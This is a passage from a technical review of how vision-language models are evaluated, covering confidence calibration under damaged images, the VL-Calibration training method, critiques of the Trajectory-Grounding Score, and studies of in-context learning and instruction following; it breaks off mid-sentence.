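| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Internal confidence identified errors far better than stated confidence on MMBench, but less well on MMMU-Pro. The results for stated confidence are a little uncertain, because Dang and colleagues entered a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a reply gave none. They also trained a small statistical model to combine the two signals. On MMStar, another general test, this cut the ECE of InternVL3.5-8B from 0.20 for either signal alone to 0.07, but raised its AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73.

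### Confidence when the image is damaged

Ferdous tested whether two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, become less confident when a photograph is damaged. Each model had to choose the right dish out of four for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlargement), each at three severities. With the clean photographs, this made 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

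Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Ferdous considers the gap between stated and internal confidence statistically robust in four conditions, because the confidence intervals of the two AUROCs do not overlap. One of the four is the clean photographs, where the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal. But the model made only one error in each of these conditions. The intervals come from resampling the same answers, so they can't show how a different error would have ranked.

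Other conditions provide better evidence. After the most severe shrinking and enlargement, Qwen2-VL made about eight errors, and AUROC was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for internal confidence. Under the strongest glare, it made about 13 errors, and AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal confidence. Internal confidence was therefore probably the better signal on moderately damaged photographs.

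That advantage disappeared in severe low light, where Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. This condition gives the most reliable comparison of the two signals because it produced about 78 errors. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for internal confidence. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking image quality before running the model, because a confidence threshold would let most of these errors through.

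The study is also limited to one subject, two models of about two billion parameters and damage made by software. Ferdous's prompt for Qwen2-VL included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may partly explain why the model's values were so close to that number. The multiple-choice format also did not let the models decline to answer.

*Know What You do not Know*, an earlier study by Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), tested larger closed models that could decline to answer. GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus were given images with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities. The study used only stated confidence because the companies did not supply token probabilities for these models. When asked what was on a sheep in a clear photograph, GPT-4V correctly identified an ear tag with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it reported nothing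 unusual, again with 95% confidence.

The three models answered 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones about each version of the images. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy at every severity on the easy questions, and ECE tended to rise with severity on both sets. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE and declined to answer hard questions more often than the others. Borszukovszki and colleagues left declined questions out of the calculation, so part of its advantage may come from skipping images it would have misread, which is useful but different from giving accurate confidences. On 13 difficult counting tasks, the models gave 95% confidence intervals for the right number. In most conditions, fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained it.

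These models are old, but newer work has found the same problem. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports that confidence stayed surprisingly stable as noise covered the part of the image needed for the answer. In *MedQ-Deg* (2026), which uses medical images, every model tested became more overconfident as image quality fell.

### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

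A model can get a geometry problem wrong because it misread the diagram or because it made a mistake in the algebra. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these errors. VL-Calibration, the training method of Xiao and colleagues, makes the model describe the image before reasoning about it. After answering, the model states two confidence scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning.

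The method rescales these to $c_{\text{vis}}$ and $c_{\text{reas}}$, between 0 and 1, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If the model gives 0.2 for what it saw and 0.9 for its reasoning, the ordinary average is 0.55 but $\Phi$ is 0.33. The lower value is appropriate because good reasoning can't make up for a misread diagram. Training with the ordinary average gave an ECE of 0.145 on Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 0.098 for the harmonic mean.

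The model then learns by reinforcement learning. It attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - 2\,(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2$$

The first two terms are the basic Brier-style reward, with its penalty doubled. The last term pulls the visual confidence towards $s$, an estimate of how well the model perceived the image. Xiao and colleagues need an estimate because the training data doesn't label descriptions as correct or incorrect.

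The estimate has two ingredients. To obtain the first, the software hides 80% of the image in random patches and runs the model again over the description it has already written. If the description really depended on the image, the probabilities of its tokens should change. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ with the full image, and $p'_t$ the one with the masked image. The average change is

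$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{p'_t(w)}$$

The second ingredient is token entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it hesitates between several:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log p_t(w)$$

The raw score is $\log(D + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids log 0. The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model wrote it with little uncertainty. The software compares each score with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a value $s$ between 0 and 1. In the final version, when an answer is wrong, training also penalises description tokens with low visual certainty up to 10% more and those with high visual certainty up to 10% less.

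This estimate is only a rough guide to whether a description is right. A model that misreads a 3 as an 8 may still be using the image, so masking would change its probabilities. Because $s$ is relative to the batch, some descriptions get low values even if all of them are correct. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, their estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives they tried.

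In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that a question asked about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, the least sensitive fifth of answers had an error rate of 10.5% and the most sensitive fifth had none. On MMVP, a test of visual details, the relation reversed, with an error rate of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive. Plain token probability was the best way to detect errors in 10 of 18 combinations of models and tests. Zhang measured answers rather than descriptions, but the reversal suggests that sensitivity to the image is not a reliable measure of certainty on its own, though VL-Calibration does combine it with entropy.

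Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE fell by a large amount, but its ECE remained high on MMMU-Pro (0.335), LogicVista (0.203) and MathVision (0.170). The trained model was also least accurate on these three tests, answering between 46% and 57% of questions correctly.

Most of the improvement had already been achieved by RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence with a Brier-style reward and lowered the average ECE from 0.421 to 0.167. Asking for two confidences without supervising the visual one lowered it only to 0.164. Adding the visual certainty estimate lowered it to 0.121, and adjusting the penalties on individual tokens brought it to 0.098.

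The training made confidence more responsive to a missing image. Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and kept the text. Mean confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698 for the original model, from 0.937 to 0.532 with RLCR, and from 0.834 to 0.218 with VL-Calibration.

Training the 4-billion-parameter model took about 240 hours of computing time on Nvidia H200 chips and required full access to its weights. After training, though, a user only has to read the two numbers the model writes.

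### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a confidence score, such as 9 out of 10, is actually assessing what it has just written. They used the original Qwen3-VL models and versions trained with VL-Calibration and other methods.

One experiment replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and measured how far the distribution of stated confidences moved. For the original 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the description made almost no difference in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration, this share rose to 82–90%, depending on the test. But the replacement descriptions were meant to fit the image and lead to the same answer, so there was little reason for confidence to change. The results for replaced answers are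 more worrying. A different answer should usually have a different chance of being right, but confidence hardly moved in 58–72% of cases before training and 78–89% after it.

Yang and colleagues also measured the model's confidence just before and just after it wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck", and found no systematic drop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that rechecks a step may confirm or correct it, and so have good reason to become more confident.

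From these experiments they developed the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where the trajectory is the description and reasoning that the model writes. The score has two forms, both based on the expected stated confidence:

$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(C = c)$$

Here $P(C = c)$ is the probability that the model states confidence $c$. TGS-self compares this value with and without access to the model's own trajectory $\tau$, averaged over all questions:

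$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

To mask the trajectory, the software leaves it in the sequence but stops later tokens from drawing information from it. TGS-pair instead compares a good trajectory with one that contains a planted error, such as a wrong number:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau_{\text{good}}) - \mu(\tau_{\text{bad}})\bigr]$$

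The testers insert errors separately into the description, the reasoning and the answer, then average the three results. Both scores range from −1 to 1, and Yang and colleagues interpret a value near zero as a sign that the model does not use its trajectory.

| Model | TGS-self, original | TGS-self, VL-Calibration | TGS-pair, original | TGS-pair, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
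| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 | −0.018 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

All the values are small. VL-Calibration lowered TGS-self below zero for both models, meaning their stated confidence was slightly higher when they couldn't use their reasoning. But for the smaller model, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.037 to 0.013, so the true value may be zero or slightly positive.

### Is masking a fair test?

TGS-self has a more basic problem, because a model whose confidence follows its reasoning perfectly can score zero. For example, a model might answer one question correctly and another incorrectly, with a confidence of 0.5 in each answer when its reasoning is removed. If the reasoning confirms the correct answer and exposes a mistake in the other, the confidences become 0.9 and 0.1. Both change in the right direction, but the average change is zero. In general, if a model is well calibrated both with and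 without its reasoning, its mean confidence equals its accuracy in both cases, so TGS-self must be zero. A model whose reasoning made it more confident in wrong answers would get a positive score.

Masking also gives the model a kind of input that never appeared in its training, an answer with no usable reasoning before it. Yang and colleagues found that confidence fell modestly as they masked 25%, 50% and 75% of the trajectory, then rose when they masked all of it. They take the rise as evidence that the model doesn't rely on its reasoning. But confidence may have risen because text with random gaps lowers it more than having no text does.

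Information from the reasoning might also reach the stated confidence indirectly. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where language models form the confidence they later state. In Gemma 3 27B, information about confidence accumulated at the token immediately after the answer, before the model had to state its confidence. Copying the internal state at that token from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence. That internal state also contained information about confidence that the token probabilities did not.

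If vision-language models work like the models Kumaran and colleagues studied, the answer tokens may already carry a judgement formed during the reasoning. A mask that only stopped the final confidence tokens from using the reasoning would still let them use that judgement. Yang and colleagues say their mask applies to every token after the trajectory, which should prevent this, but they also describe those tokens as the ones that generate the confidence, so the mask may not cover the answer tokens. Kumaran and colleagues used models without images and mostly without written reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

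TGS-pair avoids the problem with averages because the testers know which version contains the error. Its low values are better evidence that stated confidence responds weakly to the reasoning. Still, the planted errors are hard to spot. They change a median of 1.6% of the words in a description, and a separate model that saw both versions identified the flawed one only 72–76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. There is also little evidence that VL-Calibration weakens this response further in the smaller model, whose TGS-pair barely changed.

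### Does confidence need to follow the reasoning?

For some purposes, the source of a model's confidence doesn't matter. To choose which scans a radiologist should recheck, a hospital only needs discrimination. A model could achieve this by recognising which kinds of scan are difficult, without checking its own reasoning. The higher AUROC that Xiao and colleagues achieved is useful for this purpose.

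Confidence based only on difficulty is a bigger problem when someone wants to choose between several attempts at the same question. The difficulty is the same each time, so the confidence can't identify the best attempt. The separate visual confidence is supposed to show whether the model misread the image, so it also loses much of its value if it doesn't respond to errors in the description.

Confidence based on the difficulty of familiar questions may also fail on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues tested the VL-Calibration models on samples from MM-Vet, a broad test of visual abilities, and GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE rose from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA, while the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell on both. AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less in all four cases, whereas on the ten main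 tests it had risen by more than 0.2 for both models. Much of the improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore did not carry over to these questions.

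## In-context learning: whether a model learns from examples in the prompt

A user who wants a model to spot damaged parcels in photographs can describe the task in words or include solved examples in the prompt. Each solved example, called a demonstration, consists of a photograph, a question and the right answer. The prompt then ends with a new photograph and the question, without the answer. A test with $k$ demonstrations is called $k$-shot, and a test with none is called zero-shot.

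In-context learning means improving at a task because of the demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights. The obvious measure is the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gain}_k = \text{acc}_{k\text{-shot}} - \text{acc}_{0\text{-shot}}$$

An improvement from adding examples to the prompt doesn't show what the model learned from them. It may have learned how the answers depend on the pictures, or only which answer is common or how short an answer should be.

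### Shortcuts that look like learning

Suppose the question is whether a parcel is damaged, and the right answer is "yes" for 75% of the test photographs. Six of the eight demonstrations in the prompt also have the answer "yes". A model that follows the majority and always answers "yes" scores 75% without using the photographs. If it scored 60% with no demonstrations, the tester records a gain of 15 points.

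Balancing the labels in both the demonstrations and the test questions prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. If half of each have the answer "yes", always answering "yes" scores 50%. Balancing only the demonstrations removes the hint about which answer is common, but a model that happens to always answer "yes" would still score 75% if that were the correct answer to 75% of the test questions.

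A model can also copy the answer from one of the demonstrations. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) describes earlier work in which models tended to repeat the answer of the most recent demonstration, even when an earlier one was more relevant. Copying is most likely to give the right answer when the tester picks demonstrations that resemble the test question, because similar pictures often have the same answer. But Shi and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen for their similarity worked slightly worse than random ones in ChEF, and suspected that the models were copying the answers.

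Demonstrations also show the model what an answer should look like. If the scoring software accepts "bike" but not "bike rack", a few one-word examples can raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding of the pictures. This is useful to someone who needs one-word answers, but a clearer instruction or more lenient scoring might raise accuracy too.

Testers can check for these shortcuts by altering the demonstrations. Shuffling the answers among the pictures preserves the format and the number of times each answer appears, so a model that relies only on those should score as well as before. Replacing the pictures with blank ones shows whether the model's score depends on them.

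### ChEF's score and where it breaks

ChEF measures in-context learning with the Relative ICL Accuracy for Multi-Choice QA (RIAM), which divides the gain by the model's zero-shot margin over chance level:

$$\text{RIAM} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{ICL}} - \text{acc}_{0\text{-shot}}}{\text{acc}_{0\text{-shot}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{ICL}}$ is the average accuracy with one, two and three randomly chosen demonstrations. LLaVA's zero-shot margin on ScienceQA was 10.75 points. If demonstrations had raised its accuracy by 2.15 points, its RIAM would have been 0.20.

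Most of the nine models did worse with demonstrations than without. The exceptions were Otter, whose training included examples of in-context learning, and Kosmos-2. This result is weak evidence about learning from pictures, because most of the models accepted only one image at a time. Their demonstrations were text only, with a note that the text was unrelated to the picture in the question. Shi and colleagues also compared demonstrations with and without images for three models on MMBench. Otter improved slightly with the images and got worse without them, while mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4 didn't improve either way.

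RIAM itself has a flaw that matters most for weak models. On ScienceQA, where chance level is 35.80%, Kosmos-2 had a zero-shot accuracy of 34.60%, so its margin was −1.20 points. Suppose demonstrations raised its accuracy to 37.00%. Then

$$\text{RIAM} = \frac{37.00 - 34.60}{34.60 - 35.80} = \frac{2.40}{-1.20} = -2$$

An improvement gets a negative score, and a fall of the same size would get +2. For a model just above chance, the score can become very large. If its zero-shot accuracy were 36.00%, the same 2.40-point gain would give a RIAM of 12, sixty times the score in the LLaVA example, where the gain was almost the same.

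Kosmos-2 is also the model whose improvement from demonstrations is easiest to explain. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the model's trouble with the option letters, which solved examples would show it how to use. The model would then be learning the format, which is still an improvement, but the formula could count it as a loss. Reporting both accuracies and the plain difference between them avoids this problem.

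### Tasks that need demonstrations

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that are well defined without demonstrations from tasks that are not. For example, "What is the rack on the bus used for?" is well defined because the picture and the question determine the answer. Demonstrations might help, but a model can try to answer without them.

Operator induction, by contrast, can't be solved reliably without examples. If a picture shows "6 ? 2" and the model has to give the result, the answer could be 8, 4, 12 or 3, depending on what the question mark stands for. Two demonstrations, "3 ? 4" with the answer 12 and "2 ? 5" with the answer 10, show that it means multiplication. Naming objects with invented words also requires examples, because a model can't know what a "dax" is before it has seen one.

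VL-ICL Bench tests models on tasks of this kind. *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside TextVQA, a set of well-defined questions about text in photographs. The table gives the accuracy of three models with no demonstrations and with four chosen at random.

| Model | VL-ICL Bench, zero-shot (%) | VL-ICL Bench, 4-shot (%) | TextVQA, zero-shot (%) | TextVQA, 4-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
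| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.3 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 35.1 | 53.8 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.6 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 85.3 |

Accuracy rose by 19 to 27 points on VL-ICL Bench but changed by less than three on TextVQA, whose questions gave the models little to learn. A tester who used only TextVQA might wrongly conclude that these models can't learn from demonstrations.

The gains on VL-ICL Bench are real learning in the sense that the model must get the rule from the examples, but they don't necessarily show that the examples change how it reads a picture. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that some tests of this type, such as one that relabels lions as "dog", reduce to a text problem, because the model can recognise the lion as usual and then swap one word for another.

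### Demonstrations for questions that are already clear

Huang and colleagues tested whether models learn anything about well-defined tasks from demonstrations. They started with two older models, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, on TextVQA and on OK-VQA, whose questions need everyday knowledge. The demonstrations came either from the same dataset as the question or from the other one. A model that has learned a method from demonstrations should be able to use it on questions from a different dataset.

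OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations when they came from the same dataset as the test questions, but rose little or not at all when they came from the other dataset. On OK-VQA, similar demonstrations worked better than random ones when they came from OK-VQA, but worse when they came from TextVQA. Huang and colleagues suspect that answer format explains much of this. The scoring software required an exact match with a listed answer and marked at least one correct reply as wrong because it had two words instead of one. Demonstrations from the same dataset show the expected format, but those from another dataset may show the wrong one.

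They then tested newer models, half of which were trained to reason in writing. The demonstrations for these reasoning models included step-by-step reasoning as well as an answer. Each model wrote this reasoning beforehand, so that the examples had the same form as the reply it was supposed to produce. In the main comparison, the other models still got demonstrations with answers only.

With eight demonstrations on M³CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about pictures, matching the form raised LLaVA-CoT's accuracy from 42.28% with answer-only demonstrations to 50.99%. But the model scored 56.26% with no demonstrations, so matching the form recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding answer-only ones.

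Huang and colleagues compared scores with and without demonstrations for 12 open models and two ways of prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash on three reasoning tests, making 42 comparisons. For each one they took the best result from one, two, four or eight demonstrations, which favours demonstrations. Even so, that result beat the zero-shot score in only 15 comparisons, and never by more than 3.3 points. Demonstrations with reasoning beat it in 8 of 21 comparisons, and those with only answers in 7 of 21.

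On OK-VQA, by contrast, demonstrations improved the best score in 10 of 12 comparisons and raised Llama-3.2-11B from 20.05% to 44.03%. LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model built on Llama-3.2, scored 48.91% there without demonstrations, so the original model's 20.05% probably understates how many questions it could answer. OK-VQA compares replies with a list of accepted answers, whereas a second language model judged the replies on the reasoning tests. The larger gains appeared where the wording of a reply mattered more, which fits the suspicion about format.

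Huang and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning in the demonstrations by removing examples with wrong answers and by supplying correct explanations. Neither change moved VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and they conclude that models are insensitive to the quality of the demonstrations' content. This is plausible, but the experiment is not a demanding test of it. The model answers about 86% of questions correctly on one benchmark and 90% on another, so its own reasoning in the demonstrations was probably sound most of the time and left little to correct.

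The study provides good evidence that demonstrations rarely help current models with questions they already understand, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that models can't learn from demonstrations. A worked question about deserts is little help with a question about snowboards, however good the model is at learning.

### Do models use the images in the demonstrations?

dos Santos and colleagues approached the problem by damaging the demonstrations. Seven models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters wrote captions for photographs from three datasets. For each photograph, the software found the most similar pictures in a large collection and put them in the prompt with their human-written captions. The score was CIDEr-D, which compares the wording of a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to distinctive words.

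Replacing the pictures in the demonstrations with black rectangles, while keeping the captions, made little difference for most of the models, though two versions of InstructBLIP did better on two of the datasets. When the pictures were removed altogether, the LLaVA models improved, OpenFlamingo hardly changed, and the basic version of Idefics2 got much worse when it had few demonstrations, perhaps because the prompt no longer looked like anything in its training.

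Dos Santos and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much information a model draws from each earlier token as it generates text. The models attended mainly to the text of the demonstrations and made little use of the images. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models depends mostly on text.

Captioning may exaggerate how little the models use the demonstration images, however. The demonstrations were chosen for their resemblance to the new photograph, so their captions contained suitable words, such as "surfer" and "wave" for a picture of a surfer. A model can copy those words, and the usual style of a caption, without using the demonstration images. The experiment shows that the models did not need these images for captioning, but not whether they could use them in a task that requires them.

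Models trained on documents that mix many images with text generally improved or held steady with more demonstrations, while those trained on single images with captions got worse. LLaVA v1.5, one of the models trained on single images, fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good responses to them, made Idefics2 much better at captioning with no demonstrations and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. But as the number of demonstrations grew, the tuned version's performance levelled off below the basic version's, and dos Santos and colleagues put the loss at 20 CIDEr-D points. A model that has learned to follow instructions may rely less on the examples. Idefics2 was the only model they tested both before and after tuning, so other models may not show this trade-off.

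### Demonstrations against training priors

When shown a peacock with three legs, a vision-language model will often answer that the bird has two. The model has a training prior, an expectation learned in training, that birds have two legs. It may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from the prior instead. Wang and colleagues tested which explanation was right by adding demonstrations of careful counting to the prompt. If a few demonstrations correct the mistake, the model must already have been able to count the legs.

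The test has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. Of the 1,160 images in the main set, 650 agree with what a model would expect, and 510 were edited by Google's Gemini to contradict it, for example by making a stop sign diamond-shaped. Gemini also generated or redrew the ordinary pictures, so that a model couldn't recognise the edited ones by their style. Two people labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and an edited picture stayed in the test only if both chose that answer and found the image clear. This check removed 426 of the 936 edited pictures.

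The researchers tested each model with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for every number above zero and balanced the answers within each set as far as possible. They also balanced ordinary and edited pictures, so neither majority voting nor routinely giving the unexpected answer would work well.

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the models had learned only the answer format from the demonstrations, their scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

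Ordinary pictures did leave less room for improvement, since the 32-billion-parameter model already answered 86.9% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of errors that demonstrations remove:

$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{\text{acc}_{16\text{-shot}} - \text{acc}_{0\text{-shot}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{0\text{-shot}}}$$

For this model on the colour task, accuracy on edited pictures rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, which cut the error rate by 89.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, which raised the error rate by 45.8%. Relative change in error exaggerates small changes in accuracy near 100%, much as RIAM does near chance, but the accuracies themselves also show a gain on edited pictures and a loss on ordinary ones.

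Demonstrations raised the 32-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy, but the reported figures for the size of the gain are inconsistent. Given the mix of pictures, a gain of 15.1 points on edited pictures and a loss of 1.6 on ordinary ones would raise overall accuracy by about 5.7 points, but the reported overall gain is 9.7. The gain on edited pictures may be larger than stated, or accuracy on ordinary pictures may not have fallen.

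Models with roughly 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most, rising from 44.1% to 74.5% overall, but not all of that gain came from overcoming expectations. It also rose from 15.0% to 99.9% on a version of the direction task with abstract shapes, where there are no expectations to overcome. Its initial score there was close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six directions, so the examples probably corrected a misreading of the question or the required answer.

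The direction task also has its own weakness, because all its edited pictures show objects facing up or down and none of its ordinary ones do. Demonstrations that include "up" and "down" might raise accuracy on the edited pictures just by making the model more likely to give those answers. The colour and shape tasks are less open to this problem, because each answer occurs in both kinds of picture.

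### Did the content of the demonstrations matter?

Wang and colleagues repeated the blank-image check with Qwen3-VL 32B, again with 16 demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on ordinary and edited pictures together.

| Task | No demonstrations (%) | Normal demonstrations (%) | Blank images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Animal colour | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Sign shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 |

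Demonstrations without the pictures hurt more than they helped, the opposite of what dos Santos and colleagues found with captions. The model was several times larger than theirs, and the text of these demonstrations contains almost no useful information by itself, since the question never changes and every answer appears about equally often. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these two differences matters more.

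Half of the demonstrations showed strange animals or signs, which could have led the model to expect trick pictures. A separate experiment suggests that this explains at most part of the improvement. When the demonstrations showed the model how to count simple shapes, with no animals, its accuracy on the leg-counting task rose from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half the usual gain. Demonstrations about the colours of animals raised it only to 34.6%, and those about the shapes of traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%.

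Shuffling the answers gave the clearest difference between large and small models. On the tasks with abstract shapes, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers lowered Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, so the large model had evidently used the pairing of pictures and answers even when the pairing was wrong. The 2-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%, so it barely used the demonstrations.

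Some small models did worse with demonstrations than without them. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time with no demonstrations and 23.3% of the time with 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that prompt length may be the cause, since many images can push a prompt past 100,000 tokens.

### What changes inside the model

To see how demonstrations help, Wang and colleagues used a method that matches a model's visual tokens to approximate words. For the three-legged peacock, some tokens correspond to "peacock" and support the expected but wrong answer, while others correspond to "leg" and support the right one. With 16 demonstrations, four models from two families attended less to tokens that support the expected answer and more to tokens that support the right one.

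A shift in attention might accompany better answers without causing them, so the researchers gave Qwen3-VL 32B no demonstrations and hid the tokens that supported the expected answer. The model had the information it needed but was relying on the wrong part of it. Its accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3% when these tokens were hidden, but fell to 28.2% when the same number of other tokens were hidden. On the colour task, hiding the misleading tokens gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 92.2% with 16 demonstrations.

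Demonstrations did not give models abilities they lacked. In another test, Qwen3-VL counted between 8 and 16 simple shapes, so expectations about animals could not interfere. Sixteen demonstrations improved its counts for some numbers and worsened them for others, including 10 and 15. Demonstrations also improved leg counting less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Even with 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model counted the legs correctly in only 35.8% of the edited pictures, up from 4.2%.

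These results resolve an earlier doubt by showing that large models can use the pictures in demonstrations, and do so when the answers depend on those pictures. The main finding of Huang and colleagues still holds, because accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed here either. Demonstrations help most when a question is unclear without them or when the model's first guess comes from patterns learned in training. The studies so far give little reason to expect demonstrations to teach a new visual skill.

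### How the choice of demonstrations changes the score

A score for in-context learning also depends on how the examples are chosen. Li and colleagues' system, ActICL, trains a model to search a collection of solved examples, read the promising ones, discard those that add nothing and stop when it has enough. On VL-ICL Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.2% with four random examples, 69.5% with four chosen by similarity and 90.2% with four chosen by ActICL. Better selection doesn't explain all of the last gain, because the training also made the model better at answering.

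The same approach avoids this problem when a separate model answers the questions. A trained Qwen3.5-9B picked four demonstrations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights stayed the same. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% without demonstrations, 84.4% with demonstrations chosen by similarity and 87.4% with those chosen by the smaller model. Across three tests, it scored an average of 3.5 points higher with the smaller model's choices than with those based on similarity. A strong model that seems to gain almost nothing from demonstrations may therefore gain more from better ones, although a well-chosen example could also help by having nearly the same answer as the test question.

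When examples are chosen at random, accuracy also depends on which ones are drawn. Across the ten sets that Wang and colleagues drew for the leg-counting task, Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7% with 16 demonstrations, compared with 33.0% zero-shot, and the standard deviation across sets was 14.6 points. A test with only one set could easily have shown a gain as small as 6 points or as large as 35.

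## Instruction following: whether a model does what the prompt asks

Instruction following means obeying the form and conditions a request sets for the reply, such as its length, its format and what it must leave out, whether or not the content is right. Suppose a user asks a model to describe a photograph in two sentences without naming any colours. An accurate five-sentence description does not follow the instructions, but a two-sentence description of the wrong animal does if it names no colours.

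Accuracy scores often partly measure instruction following, because scoring software can only find an answer in a form it recognises. In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to follow instructions, and its score on MMMU, a set of academic questions with images, rose from 62.55% to 64.00%. They attribute part of such gains to replies that the software could read more easily. The MMMU gain was small, though, and the other model they trained, InternVL3.5-8B, fell slightly in its average over nine general tests.

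### Giving the answers new names

Label remapping is one way to test whether a model follows instructions separately from whether it answers correctly. It keeps the questions and changes only the names of the answers. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for text-only models, under the name "verbalizer manipulation". In one task, the model reports whether a film review is favourable. A natural mapping uses a word that fits, such as "positive" or "yes" for a good review. A neutral mapping uses unrelated words, such as "foo" for a good review and "bar" for a bad one. An unnatural mapping reverses the usual words, so the model has to write "negative" for a good review.

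Judging the review is equally hard in all three cases, so if the score drops with the unnatural mapping, the model is probably writing the word it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt. This is a training prior about words, like the expectation that birds have two legs.

Across nine two-label classification tasks, GPT-4's accuracy was 15.7 points lower with unnatural label mappings than with natural ones. When the mapping swapped the tasks' own label names, GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. A model that uses the swapped labels on half the questions and the original labels on the rest also scores 50%, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 was guessing. Li and colleagues note that large models did very well with swapped labels on some tasks, such as judging sentiment, so the failures must have been concentrated in others.

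ChEF adapts the test to multiple-choice questions about images. After the usual question, the prompt tells the model to use new names for the options:

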